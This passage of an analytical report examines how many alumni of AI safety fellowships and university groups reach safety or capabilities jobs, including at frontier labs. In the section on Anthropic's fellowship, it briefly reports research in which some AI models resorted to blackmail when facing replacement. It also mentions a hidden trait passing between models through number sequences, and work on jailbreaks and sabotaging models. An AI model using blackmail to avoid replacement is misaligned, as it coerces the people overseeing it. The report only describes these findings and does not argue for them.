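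Some readers objected that an assessment commissioned by the camp couldn't be independent. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, agreed that the conflict of interest was a valid concern and recommended reading the report with some skepticism. He and his co-organizer had asked Arb to work without their interference. Arb chose Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, to lead the work, although another person at Arb had taken part in early editions of the camp. These precautions help, but a client that chooses and pays its evaluator still has some influence over the result, even if everyone is honest.

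Another critic pointed out that six of the eight papers the camp listed on a fundraising site dated from 2021 or earlier, which might mean the camp had declined. Eight papers are weak evidence either way, and a count of papers would also miss anyone who took a safety job that doesn't involve publishing.

BlueDot's 2022 course allows a rough cost comparison. Its 342 places cost £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, but 85 of them were already planning to. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 would not have been working in AI safety without the course. Dividing the total by 20 gives about £7,500 each, a little below the bottom of Arb's range for the camp. This still understates the cost, since some of the 20 presumably needed a fellowship that somebody else paid for. "Working on AI safety" is also broader than being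 a researcher.

Cost per new researcher is a suitable measure for a program that tries to bring people into the field. Ryan Kidd argues that it doesn't suit MATS, whose main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible rather than to be the reason they get hired. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who are the most likely to have succeeded without it. Kidd adds that many alumni's jobs did depend on MATS, and gives Sara Price at Anthropic as an example.

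A program with that goal is best measured by the time it saves. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. This is limited evidence, because alumni were guessing what would have happened without the program, and the answers concern papers rather than jobs. Kidd's argument is reasonable, but it makes the 80% placement figure less informative about what MATS achieves, because a program that picks people who would have succeeded anyway should have a high placement figure.

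### Which programs feed the labs

LASR is the only program here that names a frontier lab as an employer in its own placement claims. It names OpenAI's evaluations team, which is a safety team, so LASR can be said to send people to labs' safety teams. The share who go to them could be 2% or 30%, since the 90% figure is compatible with both. LASR's supervisors make it plausible that people also regularly go to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LASR doesn't claim this.

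The published figures for ARENA, ML4Good, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp don't show how many of their alumni work at frontier labs. These programs mostly prepare people for a further step, and labs may well employ a good number of alumni who took that step elsewhere. The 123 people from BlueDot's 2022 course would be the easiest to check, because the organizers have already looked up each of them and would only need to add their employer and team.

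Talos and ERA's technical and policy alumni mostly seem to go to employers other than frontier labs. The employers that each program chooses to name suggest this, though they are weaker evidence than a full count. A lab might still employ some of the 25 Talos alumni outside the 58, or some of the 170 or more ERA fellows whose names aren't on the list, and neither program would have much reason to advertise someone who had gone to work on pretraining.

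## Alumni traced through career records

Career records can cover alumni who don't answer surveys, since they often still have LinkedIn profiles. The two sets of records on AI safety fellows, Christopher Clay's dataset of people from nine fellowships and MATS's tracking of its own alumni, both put about 80% of alumni in AI safety. Both also come with a figure for alumni who went to AI companies for work other than safety, a group the programs' placement figures leave out.

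### Clay's 647 profiles

Clay compiled 647 profiles during a summer project, probably in 2025. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones that he thought could lead directly to a job, though he says his choice of nine was somewhat arbitrary. MATS accounts for a third of the profiles, and ERA, Pivotal, Talos and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for about half. The rest come from Apart Labs, PIBBS (which looks for experienced researchers, such as people with PhDs), Tarbell (which trains journalists to cover AI) and IAPS (a think tank on AI policy). The nine do not include LASR Labs or the frontier labs' own fellowships.

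Clay worked from LinkedIn, so his dataset includes only people whose profiles mention their fellowship. He estimates that they are between a third and a half of all alumni, which would make the total roughly 1,300 to 1,900. Coverage seems to vary widely by program. His 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows MATS counted some months later. His 84 ERA profiles are at most 42% of ERA's 200 or more fellows, while his 62 Talos profiles are 75% of the 83 alumni in Talos's own placement figure.

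Clay used AI tools to extract the data and decided for himself who was working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined that, he replied that he had worked quickly and sorted people by eye, without a formal definition. He found that around 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. So at least 40% of everyone in the dataset worked at a nonprofit, and at most 40% did safety work at labs, startups, universities and public bodies combined. Clay describes the results as "directional".

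The dataset includes current participants as well as alumni. Clay doesn't say how he classified the participants, but current MATS fellows do safety research at a nonprofit, so counting them as employed would raise both the 80% figure and the nonprofit share.

The bigger worry is that the alumni Clay didn't find may differ from those he did. One reader suspected that most of the missing MATS alumni had left the field and stopped listing a program that their new employers wouldn't recognize. The reader thought it less likely that senior safety researchers had removed it to get fewer messages from strangers. If Clay found half of all alumni, the true share in AI safety could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if he found a third, it could be 27% to 93%. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the others to be in AI safety, the overall share would be between 53% and 60%, well below the 80%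 among those he found.

BlueDot's staff avoided this problem with their 2022 course by looking up everyone they had accepted. Clay had no such lists but, unlike BlueDot, he has no program to promote. He offers the raw data on individual request because it contains personal information.

### Lab staff outside the safety teams

Clay's post doesn't give the proportion of fellows who worked at frontier labs. One reader called this the biggest unanswered question and also asked which labs they worked at and in which roles. Clay replied that his estimate from the summer was 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. He didn't break this down by lab or role, but he offered to look at it again.

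The 4.5% could include people who don't do capabilities work, such as staff in policy, security, product or sales. It could also include some safety researchers, since Clay excluded only those whose profiles made their team clear. Anthropic and OpenAI give many technical employees the title "Member of Technical Staff", whether they work on interpretability or pretraining, so an alignment researcher with a sparse profile would look the same as a capabilities engineer.

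Other gaps in the profiles would push the number up or down. People change teams without updating their profiles, so a profile may describe the job someone was hired for rather than their current one. Someone who went into pretraining has less reason to list an AI safety fellowship, although a program as selective as MATS looks good on any résumé. Profiles also don't show what people work on day to day, which separates safety work from capabilities work in hard cases such as training on human feedback.

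Clay's reply doesn't give the number of fellows on the labs' safety teams, so his data can't show whether most alumni at labs work on those teams.

### Moving between fellowships

Clay's most solid results are about fellows who did more than one program, because counting them only requires reading what their profiles list. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) did at least one other fellowship. Eighty did one before and 72 did one afterwards, so 13 did both.

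| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
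| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The rows add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people did two of the nine.

Clay thought it inefficient that 11.1% went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. Some readers disagreed. One saw a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. Another compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships and added that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. A third wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant.

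The true share of fellows who do another fellowship is probably above 11.1%, because current participants haven't had time to do one and, as Clay notes, people are less likely to list less competitive programs. Even so, most fellows don't seem to do more than one. Many may work on a grant instead, which Clay's count doesn't capture. In MATS's two earlier surveys, about three in ten respondents were doing independent research.

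The 80% may also include people who were still in a second fellowship. If half of the 72 were still in that fellowship when Clay looked, and he counted them as working in AI safety, they would make up more than five of the 80 percentage points.

The order in which people do fellowships helps to explain who reaches the labs. ERA sends twice as many people to other fellowships as it receives from them, while MATS receives about twice as many as it sends. Clay counted direct moves between MATS and four other programs: 13 with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp, seven with ARENA and six with ERA. These counts include both directions, but most were probably moves into MATS, since 33 MATS fellows had done another program earlier and only 15 did one later. A lab hire with MATS on their résumé may therefore also be an alumnus of a smaller program that lists no lab among its successes.

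GovAI has a similar place among the policy programs, with 13 direct moves to or from ERA, nine to or from IAPS and seven to or from Talos. The IAPS number doesn't fit the rest of the data, since only four of the 12 IAPS profiles show any other fellowship. Clay may have listed some of these people under GovAI alone. The data for the smallest programs is too uncertain to rank them.

### MATS's 80%, 10% and 27%

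People usually quote three numbers from MATS's own career records: 80% of alumni work on AI safety, 10% work on capabilities and 27% work at AI companies. MATS publishes the 80% in its calls for applications. The other two come from a reader's comment in an online discussion of whether fellowships are worth funding, which gave no denominator, date or definitions for them. Elsewhere, someone writing for MATS cited "longitudinal" career data showing that alumni work in safety and capabilities roles at a ratio of 8:1. That matches the 80% and 10%, so the ratio and the percentages probably come from the same records. People now cite the ratio as evidence in the dispute over whether such programs do more good than harm.

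The closest thing to a published method is a comment in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. While correcting the 2024 survey, Kidd wrote that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. He promised to share the results, but MATS doesn't appear to have released a full table, so outsiders can't check how it classified alumni.

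If Kidd's description fits the later figures, MATS started from a complete list of its fellows, which is a better approach than Clay's. The figures probably cover people who finished before 2025, because *Apply to MATS 9.0* gives the 80% figure for that group. The same page says 10% of alumni co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 10% in capabilities.

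The three numbers overlap, since someone at an AI company may do either kind of work. They allow a rough estimate of where the safety people are:

| Out of 100 MATS alumni | At AI companies | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17 | 63 | 80 |
| Capabilities | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The totals come from the quoted figures and the rest is an estimate. It assumes that:

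- all three percentages describe the same people at the same time;
- MATS put each person in only one of safety and capabilities;
- everyone doing capabilities work is at an AI company;
- nobody at an AI company does anything other than safety or capabilities.

The estimate is still useful if the last two assumptions are wrong. If all 10 capabilities people worked elsewhere and nobody at the companies did work other than safety or capabilities, all 27 alumni at the companies would be in safety. If the companies employed all 10 capabilities people and all 10 who do neither, only seven would be in safety. So between seven and 27 of every 100 alumni do safety work at AI companies, and between 53 and 73 do it elsewhere. Even if the number elsewhere is 53, about two-thirds of the alumni in safety work are outside the companies.

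The ratio is less favorable for MATS among alumni at AI companies, at 17 to 10 in the central estimate compared with 8 to 1 among all alumni. On that estimate, more than a third of the alumni at companies would be doing capabilities work. The overall ratio is high mainly because so many alumni never go to a company.

"AI companies" probably means frontier labs, because the reader who quoted the 27% was worried about recruiting for companies like Anthropic. If the term also covers startups, the labs' share is lower. In the extreme case where all of the 10% who co-founded startups are among the 27%, only 17 in 100 alumni would be at frontier labs. If 10 of those did capabilities work, seven would be in safety. Either way, 27% is far below the 81% "frontier lab" share in MATS's 2025 survey data, which is another reason to think that column is wrong.

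Clay's figure is compatible with MATS's. If 10% of the people in his 218 MATS profiles worked at labs outside the safety teams, they would make up about 22 of his 30 or so people. The other eight or so would come from the remaining 429 profiles, a rate of about 2%, which is plausible for a group of mostly policy fellows. The two categories differ, because a lab's policy staff would count in Clay's figure but not as capabilities workers in MATS's.

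### Why the 2024 survey found so few people in capabilities

MATS's 2024 survey put 1.4% of alumni in capabilities work, about a seventh of the later figure. Part of that gap comes from how MATS handled a few late answers. Kidd says the survey originally reported 7%, which would be five people. MATS excluded two who hadn't finished the program by the cutoff and two who first answered in September 2024, too late for the analysis, which left one. Kidd calculates that including the two late respondents would make the share 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. He thinks that would be misleading too, because MATS left out several other alumni who answered late.

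Chance doesn't explain the rest very well. If 10% of the people who answered had really worked in capabilities, the chance of finding one or none among 72 would be about 0.5%, and the chance of finding three or fewer among 74 would be about 5%.

Differences in classification probably matter more. Surveyed alumni classified their own work and could choose more than one category. According to Kidd, people on the labs' safety teams generally chose alignment, and some also chose capabilities. One of the three people under capabilities described their work to MATS as "Alignment and pretraining". Someone sorting alumni from public records would have to choose one category for that person, and might also count a few people as capabilities staff who had called their own work alignment. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", so the boundary is partly a convention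 even inside MATS. Classifying four or five more of the 74 people as capabilities staff would be enough to raise their share from 4.1% to 10%.

Differences between the alumni who answered the survey and those who didn't could also explain much of the gap. If 10% of the 157 or so alumni worked on capabilities and three of them answered, the other 13 would be among the 83 or so who didn't, a rate of about 15%. Alumni who didn't answer would then have to be nearly four times as likely to work on capabilities as those who did. That is a large difference, but the late replies are some evidence for a difference in that direction. Two of the three capabilities workers replied late, and people who reply late often resemble those who never reply. With numbers this small, though, this could be a coincidence.

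Some of the difference could be real change, because the career records are more recent and follow people for longer. They also probably include everyone who finished in 2024, while the survey stopped at the summer 2023 program. MATS followed up with part of this later group, the participants in its spring 2024 extension, and reported that one of the 18 who replied (6%) was building skills in industry outside AI safety. That job may not have been capabilities work, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 27%.

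The shares don't suggest that many safety researchers left for capabilities work. The safety share was 78% in the survey and 80% in the career records, while the share doing neither safety nor capabilities work fell from about 21% to 10%. Students who finished their degrees and people who had been looking for work may have taken capabilities jobs, or MATS may have reclassified people whose answers had fallen outside its categories. Moves could also have cancelled out, with independent researchers joining capabilities teams while other people entered safety work.

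Classification and missing answers are probably the main reasons, along with some people changing jobs. MATS could test this without another survey. It already has the 74 people's answers from 2024, so it could look up the jobs they held then and hold now, and sort both by the same rules. Any difference between the answers and the 2024 jobs would come from classification, and any difference between the 2024 jobs and the current ones would come from people changing jobs.

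## Fellowships run by the labs themselves

Frontier labs that run their own fellowships know which fellows they hired without relying on surveys or LinkedIn. Anthropic has published hiring figures for its fellows since late 2025. As of its latest figures, from autumn 2026, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. OpenAI's fellowship is too new to have results.

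### How Anthropic's program works

Anthropic's fellowship started as a pilot. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, dates its launch to December 2024. Anthropic planned to start 10 to 15 fellows in mid-March 2025 and aimed for each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. According to Anthropic's launch post, several of its staff had first worked with the company through such collaborations, so the fellowship formalized an existing route into the company.

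The terms have changed a lot since then:

| Cohort | Length | Weekly stipend | Research budget per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000 a month |
| October 2025 | 2 months, with up to 4 more | $2,100 | Amount not stated |
| May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month |
| January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615 (economics and policy track) | About $15,000 a month (safety program) |

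Anthropic lists pay of $4,615 a week for its economics and policy fellows, or about $240,000 a year, which is more than twice the original rate. It is unclear whether fellows on every track get this amount.

Fellows mostly use open-source models and the public interfaces available to any paying customer. This limits what they can study but makes their experience useful to nonprofits, which work under the same restriction. In one project, fellows put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. In another project, a model that had been made to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when the two models shared a base model.

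Anthropic has used some of its fellows' work directly in its products. One fellow developed a method that uses only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic calls this method a key component of the protections for its more dangerous models.

Anthropic's fellows are not its employees. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic hired its US fellows through a third-party company, which could provide health insurance and a retirement plan. Someone counting lab staff from LinkedIn could mistake "Anthropic Fellow" for a job at Anthropic.

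The selection process for that cohort resembled hiring for a technical job. Applicants took a 90-minute Python test and then a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Those who got through had a 15-minute research discussion with a team lead from Anthropic's Alignment Science group and did a five-hour research project at home. Anthropic also contacted their references. Applicants didn't need experience in AI safety or machine learning.

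Anthropic's fellows needed the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for many full-time jobs. This excludes some people who train elsewhere.

The mentors include alumni of the independent programs. Anthropic listed 15 potential mentors for its 2026 safety cohorts, including Sara Price and Nina Panickssery, who both went through MATS.

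### How many fellows Anthropic hired

Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reported on December 11 that Anthropic had said on X that it had hired 40% of the first cohort full-time and that 80% had published their research as papers. Anthropic has since published several versions of both numbers.

| Published | Hiring | Papers | Fellows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, on X | 40% hired full-time | 80% published papers | First cohort |
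| Program page recruiting for May and July 2026 | Over 40% joined full-time | Over 80% produced papers | First cohort |
| Job posting with a January 2026 deadline | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers | "Previous cohorts" |
| Job postings by June 2026 | 25–50% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers | Previous cohorts for offers, one earlier cohort for papers |
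| Program page, autumn 2026 | Over 35% joined to work full-time on AI safety | Over 65% published work | Past cohorts for hiring, all fellows for papers |

The first three rows probably describe the same people. The October 2025 cohort had barely begun when Anthropic published the figure in the first row, so "previous cohorts" almost certainly meant only the first cohort. If Anthropic kept to its plan of 10 to 15 fellows, 40% is four to six people. In a cohort of 12, one more hire would raise the share by about eight percentage points.

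These versions also differ on whether the figure counts offers or hires. Anthropic wrote on its program page that over 40% had joined, but in its job posting that over 40% had received an offer. Both can be true if nearly everyone who got an offer accepted it, which is plausible with so few people, but Anthropic may also have used the two phrases loosely.

By June 2026 Anthropic had replaced "over 40%" with a range of 25–50%. Anthropic doesn't explain the range, but the most natural reading is that the offer rate was 25% in one cohort and 50% in another. The autumn figure of over 35% fits inside that range. It is also a stricter measure, since it counts only people who joined for safety work rather than everyone with an offer. The fall from over 40% to over 35% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic became less willing to hire its fellows.

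The figure for papers changed more, falling from 80% to over 65%. Early in 2026 Anthropic attributed the 80% to "previous cohorts", but its later postings attributed it to only one earlier cohort. The newest figure covers a program that had taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Part of the fall is due to timing, because fellows who started in July 2026 were still at work that autumn and research often takes months to appear after a fellowship ends. Later cohorts may also have been less productive, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures by cohort that would show whether they were.

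Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 200 belonged to "past cohorts". If all of them did, over 35% would be more than 70 people, and if only half did, it would be more than 35 people. The 27% of MATS alumni at AI companies would be about 120 people. The two groups can overlap, since a MATS alumnus can do Anthropic's fellowship afterwards.

The 35% counts only fellows who joined Anthropic "to work full-time on AI safety," so the share who joined in any role could be higher. Anthropic hasn't published a finer breakdown by type of work, such as the shares who joined its alignment, interpretability, safeguards or other teams. It also decides what counts as AI safety, and people it hired for safety work may have changed teams since.

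Anthropic's count should be accurate for the people it hired, since it pays them. But the count comes from a recruiting advertisement, so Anthropic chooses which cohorts to include and which number to print, and a high chance of a job attracts applicants. It says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety at other organizations, but doesn't give a number or name the employers. The remaining 65% or so could mostly be at nonprofits and universities, or many could have left the field.

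The hiring rate also doesn't measure how well the program trains people for the field in general. Anthropic watches its fellows work for four months, which is a long job trial, and an employer would expect to hire a large share of the people who pass its tests and complete such a trial. Anthropic might have hired some of them anyway through an ordinary application.

### Five tracks in place of one

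Until 2026 the program covered only safety. Anthropic then added a separate posting for AI security fellows, who would use AI to defend code and infrastructure. Both postings had a deadline of January 12, 2026, and applicants could choose only one. On May 14, Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding the program significantly. Applicants can now choose from five tracks: safety, security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems and performance, and economics and policy.

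Anthropic attributes the expansion to the success of the safety program and says it is "expanding it across teams at Anthropic". The clearest example of a track outside safety is reinforcement learning. Its possible projects include working on learning algorithms and building training environments that make Claude, Anthropic's AI model, more capable in the fellow's own area of expertise. This is capabilities work under the usual definition, and Anthropic calls some of the fellows' projects "capabilities-focused". Other possible projects in the track include safety-related environments and research on how models generalize, so a reinforcement learning fellow might do either kind of work. None of the track's seven listed mentors is among the 15 in the safety posting.

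Anthropic also changed its description of the people it wanted. In the safety-only posting, it looked for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and excited to move into safety research. In the wider program, it looks for people motivated by making AI safe and beneficial for society and excited to move into AI research. A person could meet the newer description without any particular interest in the risks that led others to set up fellowships in this field.

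Anthropic expected the tracks to require heavily overlapping skills and said it would consider each candidate for all of them by default, although it asked for preferences. Someone who applied for the safety track could therefore receive an offer from the reinforcement learning track. Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research and handles Anthropic's applications, provides program support to fellows in safety and security. Anthropic directly supports fellows on capabilities projects, and it said it was working to separate their applications from the safety and security ones in future rounds. By autumn, the economics and policy track had its own application form.

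USC Viterbi's September notice still combined the tracks, referring students interested in any of the five to the safety program's page. The school aimed the notice at people graduating in December, while the 2024 pilot had concentrated on mid-career professionals.

The expansion shows that Anthropic now uses fellowships to recruit for its wider technical workforce and considers safety applicants' skills useful there. It doesn't show that safety fellows have moved into capabilities work. The hiring figures include almost no one from the new tracks, because fellows who started in July 2026 weren't due to finish until November. The 35% therefore comes almost entirely from safety and security fellows. Separate tracks could even make the safety track a more reliable source of safety staff, if people who mainly want to build better models no longer have to enter through it.

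The economics and policy track leads to a different part of the company, the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* describes it as around 30 people led by co-founder Jack Clark. It combines three older teams, including the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. A fellow who joined the Institute might study unemployment or AI-assisted hacking, so counting all its jobs as "safety" or all as "other" would misclassify some of them.

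### Fellows who help to improve Claude

Two other Anthropic fellowships, in STEM and conceptual reasoning, have little to do with the pipeline from AI safety courses. They are for experts in other subjects, run from January 12 to May 8, 2027, and pay between $100,000 and $167,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. The economics and policy track would pay roughly $78,000 over the same 17 weeks.

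STEM fellows need a PhD in science or engineering and professional experience. They find research problems that Claude can't yet handle, then build datasets, simulations and tests around them. Conceptual Reasoning fellows do similar work in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, where many questions have no single answer that a computer can check. Their work includes building reinforcement learning environments for problems that require judgment.

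More than 20 STEM fellows took part in a pilot earlier in 2026, and Anthropic says the material they produced is now used in Claude's training. Anthropic gives STEM fellows its frontier models and internal tools to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities", while safety fellows mostly use publicly available ones. Much of the STEM fellows' work is capabilities work by the usual definition. The fellowships are temporary, and Anthropic hasn't published a hiring figure for the pilot. Anyone tracing careers can no longer assume that someone with "Anthropic Fellow" on their résumé trained in AI safety.

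### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot for outside researchers. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. OpenAI staff mentor the fellows, who must each produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation's offices in Berkeley, where Anthropic's fellows also have a workspace. OpenAI gives them credits to use its models through the public interface, but no access to its internal systems.

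The announcement mentions a stipend but not the amount. Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, a news summary, gives it as $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Both figures are the same as Anthropic's rates for its mid-2026 cohorts. If they are right, OpenAI was probably matching Anthropic's offer.

OpenAI says its program is meant to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent", but its announcement doesn't mention hiring or where that talent should work. Anthropic, by contrast, tells applicants that doing well may show they are suited to a full-time job there. OpenAI may still hire some of its fellows, but there will be no outcomes to count before 2027, and OpenAI hasn't said it will publish them.

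The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) criticized the fellowship's timing, noting that OpenAI announced it hours after a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, one for controlling AI systems more capable than people (superalignment) and one for preparing for very advanced AI (AGI readiness). A third, Mission Alignment, closed in February 2026. The Next Web interpreted the fellowship as OpenAI paying outsiders to do safety research instead of rebuilding its own teams.

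The coincidence in timing is weak evidence for this, since a program with an office partner, mentors and an application form must have taken more than a few hours to set up. The closures matter more for where the fellows will end up working. OpenAI still has safety staff, including the team that at least one LASR alumnus joined, but fellows have one fewer place to take a safety job each time a dedicated team closes. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team until 2024, is now on Anthropic's list of mentors. Some OpenAI fellows could follow him to a competitor, especially if they work in the same offices as Anthropic's fellows.

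### Residencies, and Google DeepMind's use of MATS

Before it set up the fellowship, Anthropic had another way of hiring people from outside machine learning. Its posting *Resident* described a program of 6 to 12 months for people with strong records in other fields to become machine-learning researchers. Anthropic wanted applicants who were curious about scaling laws (how performance improves as models grow), interpretability and training on human feedback. These topics are relevant to both safety and capabilities research, and Anthropic did not promise residents either kind of work.

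The residency was closer to a normal job than the fellowship is. Anthropic listed salary, equity and staff benefits for residents, and said strong candidates would be open to a full-time role if they were a good fit. In a later job advertisement, Anthropic offered a six-month residency as another way into the position and expected residents to become permanent if they did well. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many residents it has taken or kept, so it's unclear whether residencies or the fellowship have supplied more staff.

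Google DeepMind does not appear to run its own safety fellowship, but its researchers mentor fellows in outside programs. Victoria Krakovna, who works on its AGI Safety & Alignment team, mentors MATS fellows in London on projects such as testing defenses against poisoned training data and against models that deliberately sabotage decisions. Callum McDougall, also at DeepMind, supervises at LASR.

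These fellows belong to MATS or LASR, so the alumni DeepMind hires appear only in those programs' combined placement figures. DeepMind could count them from its own staff records, as Anthropic does with its fellows, but it has less reason to publish the number because it has no cohort of its own to advertise.

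## University groups and the programs that serve them

University groups have no equivalent of the records Anthropic can use to count the fellows it hires. None appears to have published the share of its members who went on to work at a frontier lab, or in AI safety at all, though the groups do name some of their alumni. The only count comes from Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and advises the groups. It found about 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs who had earlier taken part in its programs, but it didn't say how many worked at labs.

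### How the Harvard and MIT groups began

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in spring 2022 to encourage undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. Its founders had already spent a semester handing out books on threats to humanity's survival and running reading groups and weekly dinners. They then individually emailed the students they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all joined.

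After three months the group had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering a career in the field. This is weak evidence that the group changed anyone's plans, because its rough test for admission was "considering career in alignment".

The group met for two hours over dinner on Monday evenings. Members had no homework and spent about half of each meeting silently reading the same material, such as interpretability work from Anthropic and Redwood Research, before discussing it. The founders described their plan as a funnel that would produce more safety researchers. Students would take an introductory course, train in machine-learning engineering, and then do research projects in groups of one to three with paid advisers. The founders also acknowledged the risk of introducing AI to students who later helped build harmful systems.

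MIT AI Alignment began the same year. In a joint update in late 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment reported that over 230 people had applied for their introductory course and about 130 had enrolled, of whom about 60 were still attending. Dropout was higher at MIT. A later job placement rate would depend heavily on which of these numbers the groups used as the denominator. If 12 participants took AI safety jobs, that would be 20% of those still attending but 9% of those who enrolled.

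Lab staff were involved from the start. The organizers adapted their course from one by Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI. They also ran two retreats for a total of 85 people, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field, but the organizers didn't give an exact number or report what those people went on to do.

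The organizers recruited through advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also important. They thought this worked well, but it may also attract students who would find capabilities work just as interesting. An organizer at the University of Southern California, replying to the update, said many members there were still not convinced that advanced AI threatened humanity's survival. Students who learn machine learning in such a group without accepting that claim have less reason to insist on a safety job later.

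The two groups also paired 20 students with research mentors. One organizer thought the students would mostly gain skills rather than produce useful results, and had told them that some of his projects probably wouldn't help with alignment.

### What the groups do now

The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that Harvard's AI safety student group, now called the AI Safety Student Team, had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and that about 50 other students were taking its course. MIT AI Alignment puts its membership "in the hundreds" in *About MAIA* and describes itself as a club for people worried about human extinction due to AI.

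The MIT group's main course lasts eight weeks. During term, sections of about 10 people meet weekly with two facilitators over a free dinner. The group calls the course a "fellowship", but participants aren't paid or expected to do research, so a "fellowship" on a student's résumé can mean much less than one at MATS. People who finish the course can apply for membership. Members get 24-hour access to an office, computing resources, teaching based on ARENA's curriculum, and small-group conversations with researchers, recently including Josh Clymer of OpenAI.

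The Harvard and MIT groups also run a joint weekend retreat each semester. edwardf8 (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student who attended in March 2026, describes in *Are we cooked?* arriving "very anti-company" and hearing talks by people from Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. After the first day, the student wrote that "maybe working at OpenAI isn't inherently wrong, as long as you have good intentions". Some of the lab staff at the retreat saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival and thought a lab was the best place to do something about it.

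The student left more sympathetic to that view but still planned to go to graduate school and still favored strict regulation. One person's notes can't establish how often these weekends lead students to work at labs, but they show how that could happen even if no one there offers them a job, because students meet lab employees who share their worries.

### The 2023 press account

In a 2023 article about the campus groups' funding, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, the Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to train young people who would get jobs at leading companies and "agitate for change from the inside". If so, the groups were meant to send alumni to the labs.

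The phrase is the reporter's, and the article doesn't quote anyone at the funder using it. The Post connected the plan to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, about why the funder began to prioritize AI risk in 2016. The Post cited a passage about how little status or money there was in the subject at the time. The article also noted that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic, which is a reason to read the funder's account of its motives with some care.

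Open Philanthropy described its aims more broadly. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, told the *Washington Post* that the risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people saw them as speculative. In an online reply titled *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an employee said the funder was very excited by the organizers' work and thought AI and other emerging technologies could threaten billions of lives. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists about $6.8 million in grants to student organizers from 2022 to 2024, intended to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. The money also went to groups on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and rationality, so only part of it was for AI safety.

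Grant descriptions are usually written broadly, so they can omit labs without contradicting the Post's account. But the Post also reported that the clubs helped students find jobs at nonprofits as well as AI startups, and the Harvard founders wanted more safety researchers, wherever those researchers worked. Getting people into labs was probably one of several hopes.

The Post also reported that undergraduate leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year. The funder said that was the rate for full-time work, and that students who worked fewer hours were paid proportionally less. The funder also said that less than 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars it had spent in the area had gone to student groups and courses. Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduate organizers at the start of 2025, though graduate students could still get stipends.

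### Where alumni went

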